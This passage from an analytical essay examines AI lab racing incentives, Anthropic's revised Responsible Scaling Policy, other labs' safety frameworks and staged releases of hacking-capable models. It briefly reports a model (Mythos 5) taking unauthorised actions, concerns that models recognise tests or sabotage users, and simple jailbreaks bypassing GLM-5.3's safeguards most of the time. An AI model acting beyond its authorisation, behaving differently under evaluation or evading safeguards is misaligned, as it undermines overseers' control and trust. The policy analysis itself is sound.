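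One firm's promise to wait doesn't work when there are three firms, because the other two still race each other. Qi assumes that the leader keeps 60 per cent of the market however many competitors it has. With a third firm, each follower's share then falls to 20 per cent and the first release comes at about 0.28 instead of 0.72, so Qi infers that a concentrated industry is safer. But if each follower's share stays at two thirds of the leader's, as in the two-firm case, the three firms get three sevenths, two sevenths and two sevenths of the market, and the first release stays at 0.72. The promise fails in both cases, but the third firm speeds up the race only if it takes a larger proportion of the existing follower's share than of the leader's.

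Labs that say they would lose too much by slowing down alone must therefore be thinking of something that Qi's game leaves out, most likely the effect on their next model. A lab that comes first can spend its extra revenue on chips and researchers, so a lab that comes second this year may rank lower next year.

### Earlier models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the best-known earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the more safety it gave up, the more likely a disaster that hurts everyone. (Qi calls this a two-by-two game, but it allows any number of teams and any degree of caution.)

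How much safety a team gives up depends partly on how much it minds losing. Suppose two fully careful teams each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one can raise its chance to 70 per cent by accepting a 20 per cent risk of disaster if it wins. A team that cares only about winning safely will accept the risk, because its chance of a safe win rises from 50 to 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8). A team that would be just as happy with its competitor's safe success will not, because the chance that either team succeeds safely would fall from 100 to 86 per cent.

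Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams, more hostility between them, and more knowledge of one another's progress can each increase the danger. A team that learns it is slightly behind may take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. This is a problem for anyone who wants labs to prove their restraint by disclosing what they have built.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all of them then at OpenAI, were more hopeful. They treated safe development as a collective action problem, in which companies would prefer to be careful together but fear being careful alone. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they:

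- trust one another
- gain a lot from everyone's caution
- lose little if a competitor cheats
- gain little by cheating themselves
- would all suffer if nobody were careful.

Askell and colleagues also doubted that being first is an advantage, which Qi assumes. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and from how customers and regulators respond. If these benefits outweigh those of being first, α is effectively below one half and there is no reason to race. The first lab's advantage may also stay small if AI customers can switch models easily. But even with α at 0.51, the first release comes almost a third earlier than it would without a race.

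They also warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them behave that way. Labs may be competing to stay ahead rather than to reach a particular goal. If so, they will face each other repeatedly and have a chance to punish any lab that stops cooperating.

### Several sellers can hold a price that one cannot

Competitors can sometimes help one another keep a promise. Two 1987 papers, Gul's *Noncooperative Collusion in Durable Goods Oligopoly* and Ausubel and Deneckere's *One Is Almost Enough for Monopoly*, showed that several sellers of a durable good can sometimes keep its price high where Coase's lone seller could not.

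A lone seller struggles to keep its price up because nobody else punishes it for cutting. With two sellers, a cut by one can start a price war that drives the price down to cost, and fear of that war keeps both prices up. The threat is believable because, once one seller charges only its cost, the other cannot gain by charging more.

Suppose n sellers share a weekly profit equally. One that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole week's profit, gaining n − 1 shares, and then earns nothing once the price war begins. It will keep to the high price if

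n − 1 ≤ δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

so the discount factor δ must be at least (n − 1)/n. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the weekly δ is 0.998, and the arrangement could in principle hold together more than 500 sellers. But a market for a durable good gradually runs out of buyers. If sales shrink by 10 per cent a week, next week's profit is worth only about 0.9 of this week's, and the arrangement can hold at most nine sellers. For the same reason, the sellers must spread their sales over many rounds, as a single seller who relies on reputation must.

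The same condition applies if labs play Qi's game again with every new generation of models. Two labs that both wait earn 0.358 each per generation. A lab that stops waiting gains about 0.07 once, then loses about 0.07 in every later generation because the race resumes. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the discount factor δ from one generation to the next is at least one half. Qi cites a count of 12 developers of very large models by mid-2025. With 12 labs, δ would have to be at least 11/12, or 0.917. Two generations a year and an annual interest rate of 20 per cent give a δ of 0.913, which is just too low.

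AI labs meet some of these conditions. Their prices and public releases are easy to see, they release new models often, and their market is growing rather than running out of buyers. But as with a single lab's reputation, the threat won't deter labs that come to believe one model will decide everything, or prevent breaches that nobody notices.

Open weights are a bigger obstacle, because a developer that already gives its weights away has no price to defend and so does not fear a price war. Labs that punished one another by releasing dangerous models would also harm the public, and nobody could take back the published weights. A price war between sellers of washing machines, by contrast, benefits customers, and the sellers can end it by raising prices again. A safer threat for labs would be to undercut the offender's ordinary products, although competition law might forbid them to agree on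 that.

### "Somebody else will release it anyway"

Labs often defend a release by saying that withholding the model would achieve nothing, because a competitor will soon offer the same capability. Anthropic used a version of this argument in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. Similarly, Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

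Even if "somebody else will release it anyway" is true, withholding a model may still prevent damage, and how much depends on how soon the competitor releases and whether companies use the time to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacking model would do damage of 10 a month if anyone could use it, and that a competitor will publish an equivalent in six months. Withholding the model until then prevents damage of 60. If companies use the time to repair their software, and this reduces the damage to 7 a month for the following year, withholding prevents another 36, for a total of 96. If the competitor is only a month behind and nobody repairs anything, withholding prevents just 10.

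A release can also shorten the lag that supposedly made the release harmless, because competitors learn what is possible and can train their own models on the released model's answers.

A competitor's decision to release also depends on what it expects other labs to do. Suppose several labs would each hold back if the others did. If a lab thinks each of two competitors has a 30 per cent chance of releasing this year, it expects at least one release with a probability of 51 per cent. With five such competitors, the probability is 83 per cent. Modest doubts about each lab can therefore add up to a strong expectation that somebody will release, and a lab that releases because of that expectation confirms the other labs' doubts. A credible promise from one lab can help even if it doesn't bind the others, because it removes one of their reasons to expect a release.

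What the competitor releases also matters. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which gains from that comparison. But if they are right, an attacker who can use GLM-5.3 has little need of a well-guarded hosted model, so the case for withholding one is weaker than before GLM-5.3 appeared. That doesn't mean Anthropic might as well have published its own weights six months earlier.

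### How long the lead lasts

The best way to measure the lag depends on what the lab is worried about. For revenue, the lag lasts until another company offers customers something equally good. For public safety, the relevant endpoint is often when somebody publishes weights that anyone can run without safeguards.

The largest closed labs have models of very similar capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on an index that combines many tests, and Google's best model tied with another of Anthropic's. A lab that withholds a model may therefore start losing customers almost at once.

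Open-weight models take longer to catch up. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

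The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. The lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score higher than the closed one. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

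These figures may understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Closed labs also sometimes hold back their best models, and the comparison starts when a model is released rather than when the lab could first have released it.

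A model can be further behind in dangerous skills than it is on average across many skills. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind overall by Raschka's measure. But Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 per cent on a test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. It got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which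 would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Later measurements found a similar lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

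A lab that withholds a hacking model can therefore expect to keep it out of general circulation for roughly half a year, provided the other closed labs also guard theirs. The lab may lose customers long before then, so the replaceability argument applies better to its revenue than to the danger to the public.

Half a year is useful only if defenders can act in that time. A repair protects nobody until users install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used published Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

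Given the lag, a lab might also find a temporary restriction easier to keep than a permanent one. It could promise to withhold a capability until somebody publishes weights that match it, and let an outside body such as AISI decide when that has happened. The lab would have to resist temptation for months rather than forever, and it could not use a competitor's weaker model as an excuse. It would still lose any customers who moved to another closed lab in the meantime.

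## What happened to the pledges to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise by an AI lab to stop work under stated conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy required the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026. It has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. On 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

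### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

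Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such models would be like. The pledge was therefore most precise for the models that would be easiest to make safe.

Anthropic's pledge had one narrow exception. The company could loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, but not because a commercial rival had a better product. One example of such an emergency was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

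The policy set no penalty for breaking or rewriting the promise, so only Anthropic's reputation backed it. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped in 2023 that the pledge would push its staff to finish safeguards in time, that competitors would adopt similar policies, and that governments would act once models crossed dangerous thresholds. It already suspected then that one company could not build the safeguards for the highest levels alone.

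### How the exceptions grew

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but a new footnote widened the exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that its models would add little to the danger. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 clause had required a looming catastrophe and talks with governments, whereas the 2024 clause required only a careless competitor, as judged by Anthropic itself.

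Anthropic also dropped smaller promises. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had built models at the current one. Under version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that very few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards. It activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month. From the timing alone, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had learned something about insiders or had found the original standard too hard to meet.

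The pledge had some effect. To comply with ASL-3, Anthropic developed filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and it says the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version.

### Why Anthropic removed the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

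The announcement listed three more difficulties. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the highest levels looked very hard for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Test results were also much more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

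Anthropic said it could have solved its problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply with them easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, because quietly weakening the standards would have been much harder to notice than announcing a rewrite.

### What Anthropic still promises

The new policy has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

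| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help for well-funded teams to make novel weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
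| Models in positions of trust that could sabotage their users | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely |
| Models that automate AI research | Security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests and reports with outside review | A strong argument that neither leading states, nor company insiders up to the chief executive, nor the models themselves could cause a catastrophe |

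The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself widens as the danger grows. It expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons, but for automated research it promises a programme of work and says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety.

Anthropic also has to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress on them. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would match or beat everything found by outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach, although Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in this one.

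Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The section on misaligned models in its August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The section also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

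Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether each assessment is good enough and what to do as a result. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, and Anthropic must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to obtain regulation. Outside review is compulsory if the trust asks for it, or if a report on a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could greatly accelerate AI research) omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

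These duties make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, and Cripps and colleagues' work on reputation suggests that better information makes restraint last longer. But a report can describe a model as dangerous without obliging anyone to withhold it.

### Three promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the pledge to pause.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
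|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
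| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic decides whether a scenario applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgment. When Anthropic was unsure about its own models, it used to lean towards more safeguards, as it did with biology. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has no obligation when it is unsure about competitors, because the promises apply only when the evidence is clear or strong.

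Neither promise to delay applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to release is greatest. The condition for the lead scenario is also hard to meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The careful-competitors scenario requires good evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic were 90 per cent sure that each of five competitors was careful, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 59 per cent sure that all five were.

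If every lab adopted the second promise, they could either all be careful or all be careless while each truthfully said that its condition had not been met. The result would depend on what the labs expected of one another, as in Myerson's game with two possible second meetings. Such a promise can sustain existing cooperation but does little to start it.

### The threshold that Anthropic reached in November

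The definition of a highly capable model has changed repeatedly. In version 3.0, it was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

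In Anthropic's example of doubling, better methods and more computing power normally multiply the effective resources behind a model by 9 in a year. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two years' worth into one, multiplying the resources by 81. To meet the threshold, the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over an extended period without much help from AI. If progress would otherwise have slowed to a factor of 3 a year and AI tools restored it to 9, the tools would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met because overall progress would be no faster than before.

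METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the August report with unusually broad access to the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

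Five days after that review, Anthropic changed its position. It was about to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said in an amendment filed on 10 November that it had now met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document published the day before said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably had not. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

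Version 2.2 also had a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI development, though it was defined differently, and Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without the safeguards that threshold required. A similar finding under that version could have forced the company to pause, but Anthropic had dropped the pledge less than nine months earlier. Under version 3.4, the finding probably satisfies the first half of the lead scenario, but the second half is unlikely to hold because competitors are so close.

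### For and against the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the new version by arguing that rigid rules bind a company to the wrong things, that thresholds distort the assessment of risk, and that a pause by one company achieves little.

Anthropic's history supports the complaint about rigid rules. The first version required tests every three months, and the company found that this made its teams test often rather than well. In a 2024 review of its compliance, reproduced on the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round three days late and said the delay had improved the results. The first version would also have triggered ASL-3 once a model could copy itself and survive without human help, but Anthropic later decided that early forms of this ability did not call for such strict measures. These are good reasons to correct the rules, but version 2.0 corrected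 them and still kept the pause.

Thresholds can distort an assessment because the people who decide whether a model has crossed one know how much their company stands to lose if it has. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but admitted that the decision was more subjective than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than the previous one. Removing the consequence of crossing a threshold removes the reason to bias the result, but giving the decision to an outsider would have done the same and left the pledge intact. Anthropic did not do this, and Appendix A still ties promises to delay to a threshold that the company assesses itself.

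How much a pause by one lab achieves depends on how far ahead the lab is and on what others do with the time. Six months without a freely available hacking model can be valuable if companies use them to fix their software. But the old pledge covered training as well as release, and a lab that stops training loses ground each month to competitors that continue.

Critics of the rewrite object that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. In October 2023, for example, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, defended such policies in an essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. The critics also argue that a promise isn't a commitment if its maker can revise it.

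Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and followed its own procedure for changing it. That answers a charge of breach, but not the objection that people had already acted on the promise. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on policies of this kind. Like the house builders on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, these recruits and lawmakers had already made their decisions when Anthropic reconsidered its policy.

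The critics are right that the 2023 pledge was not a commitment in the economist's sense. The same objection applies to every promise in the current version, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose any change and the board can approve it after consulting the trust. Since February, Anthropic has used this freedom both to strengthen the policy and to weaken it. Version 3.2 allowed the trust to demand outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed access to the unredacted risk reports from all regular staff to at least 200 employees.

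### Temptation or learning

To tell whether Anthropic gave in to temptation or learned something new, we have to ask whether it would have written an exception for these facts into the promise in 2023, before anybody trusted the company.

Anthropic could have written an exception for competition into its pledge. It knew in 2023 that it had capable rivals, and it had considered what to do about reckless developers, since the emergency clause was about them. That clause applied only if catastrophe was imminent. An exception for ordinary competition would have given people much less reason to trust the company, so dropping the pledge because of competition looks like giving in to temptation.

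The difficulty of building the highest safeguards is an even weaker excuse, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not build them in time.

Anthropic does seem to have learned two other things: its tests were less conclusive than it had expected, and governments moved more slowly than it had hoped. Slow governments weaken the case for pausing alone, because a pause was partly meant to give them a reason and time to act. Inconclusive tests are a reason to change how a company decides that a model is dangerous, but not what it does after deciding that.

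Anthropic did not drop the pledge in order to release a particular model, as the lab in the earlier example would have done. By its own account, no pause was due. This makes simple greed a less likely explanation, but it fits the theory quite well. A company that expects to have to keep an expensive promise does better to withdraw it early, when that looks like a change of policy, than to break it when the time comes.

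The record cannot show whether Anthropic would have paused if it had kept the pledge, because the pledge was tested only at ASL-3, where the safeguards were affordable and ready in time. The record also cannot show what the people who approved the rewrite privately wanted. Outsiders don't need to know this to judge the next promise. The rules allowed a sincere company and a cynical one to make the same revision, so they gave little protection against either.

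### Pauses without a pledge

Anthropic has nevertheless paused several times since it stopped promising to. Version 3.1 had stated that the company remained free to do so. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one, the model Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause.

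On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided that the models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would wait longer if necessary. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models.

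The company stopped because its safeguards were not good enough for its next model, which is close to what the old pledge would have required. But this time Anthropic set the standard itself, after the fact, and will decide alone when its safeguards meet it.

The delay is further evidence that a company can slow down by itself for a while. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close together American labs are. If a competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week pause fits within that lead, but a year-long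 one would not. Anthropic's position is therefore consistent, but it means the company will hold back only for as long as it can do so without falling behind.

The cost of this delay is hard to estimate. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. They had been on the market for less than two weeks, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Many things move a share price in a day, and investors may have liked other parts of the announcement. But if investors reward restraint, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it appears.

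The size of the offering also suggests that dropping the pledge in February did not scare investors away. People in the AI safety community, which Nolan says Anthropic once counted as its closest ally, minded most.

One of these critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, credits Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) with making substantial sacrifices to do the right thing on some occasions, but finds it deeply disappointing on others. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will draw competitors into a "race to the top" on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a leading company also pulls its competitors into a faster race to build powerful AI, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He notes that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks that the example would be less powerful.

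### What other labs allow themselves

OpenAI's safeguards can also depend on what its competitors do. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements for that danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

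This exception is narrower than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0, which applied even when a competitor was only about to cross a threshold. It still lets the least careful company set the standard. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10 and several labs are at 9. If a competitor releases a comparable model at 3, the clause allows each of them to drop to just above 3. They won't necessarily do so, and the condition about overall risk should sometimes stop them, but each lab judges for itself whether that condition is met.

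Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser still. In the February 2025 version, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. It did not specify any event that had to happen before it could decline to adopt them, or promise to stay ahead of the least careful developer.

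| Framework | What a competitor must do | What the lab may then do | Limits on the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Bring about an extreme emergency | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Cross a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Public acknowledgement of the risk and a case to the US government |
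| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing, as the general promise to pause has gone | Continue, unless a scenario in Appendix A applies | Approval by board and trust if the argument rests heavily on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards for that danger | Confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, an announcement, and stronger safeguards than the competitor's |
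| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar measures | Not adopt the measures itself | None stated |

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has recently been stricter than its published exception. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and said that November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A framework sets the minimum a company says it will do, and the company may do more for a while when it is under public scrutiny.

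### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Researchers have tried to measure compliance more broadly. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero.

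These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret from thieves would score badly. The low score is still informative for customers and governments, because they cannot rely on precautions they cannot see. The White House commitments also included nothing as expensive as withholding a finished model, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether a company would do that.

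The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. The signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. That last promise is hard to reconcile with a policy under which Anthropic cannot commit to its own safety recommendations unless competitors follow them too.

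Twelve companies had published frameworks by 2025. The comparison that graded their wording on pauses also gave each an overall mark, based on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The marks ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company could have reached 52 per cent by combining the best practices already in the twelve documents, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without waiting for better science. Nobody can yet judge whether the companies keep their hardest promise, because it is tested only when a lab has a model that it wants to release but cannot make safe.

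## What happened to models released only to selected users

OpenAI tried a gradual release four years before any lab had a safety framework. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but published only a version with 124 million weights. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use that model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. In May it published a version with 355 million weights, after considering how easily people could misuse each size and how soon others would build something similar. A version with 774 million followed in August, after OpenAI had studied misuse with outside researchers. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

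By then, withholding the full GPT-2 protected little, because two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own model of the same size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI was also giving the weights away, so it lost no sales by waiting. GPT-2 shows that a lab can spread a release over nine months and look for harm at each step, but it is weak evidence of what a lab will do when a release is worth billions.

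### From fifty organisations to the public in nine weeks

Anthropic had much more to gain from releasing Claude Mythos. It announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

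On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, both are the same underlying model with different filters. When the filters flag a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic lifted the hacking filters in Mythos 5.

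| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Safeguards | Dollars per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Selected partners only | 25 and 125, after free credits |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Partners must meet security requirements | No change announced |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone | Filters for hacking, biology and chemistry | 10 and 50 |
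| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Users of Mythos Preview | Hacking filters lifted | 10 and 50 |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody | Both suspended | None |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions | List approved by the US government | No change announced |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Everyone | One more hacking filter | 10 and 50 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Everyone | May look for software flaws but not write attacks | 10 and 50 |
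| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted US organisations | Looser filters for approved work | No separate price announced |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone | Filters for hacking and biology | 8 and 40 |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations, which can apply | Looser filters for approved work | 8 and 40 |

The first price may not have mattered much. Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in free credits and planned to charge $25 and $125 only after that, but two months later it released Mythos 5 at less than half that price. Partners who still had credits in June would never have paid the original rate.

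The table doesn't show a price cut made in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the base price stayed the same while the price of cached input, meaning text the model has already processed, fell by 75 per cent. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimated that this would make a typical workload 25 per cent cheaper and long automated tasks up to 45 per cent cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a further 20 per cent cut in all three prices. A customer who sent the same tokens in November as in June would therefore have paid about 40 per cent less for typical work and up to 56 per cent less for long automated tasks.

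### What Anthropic had promised

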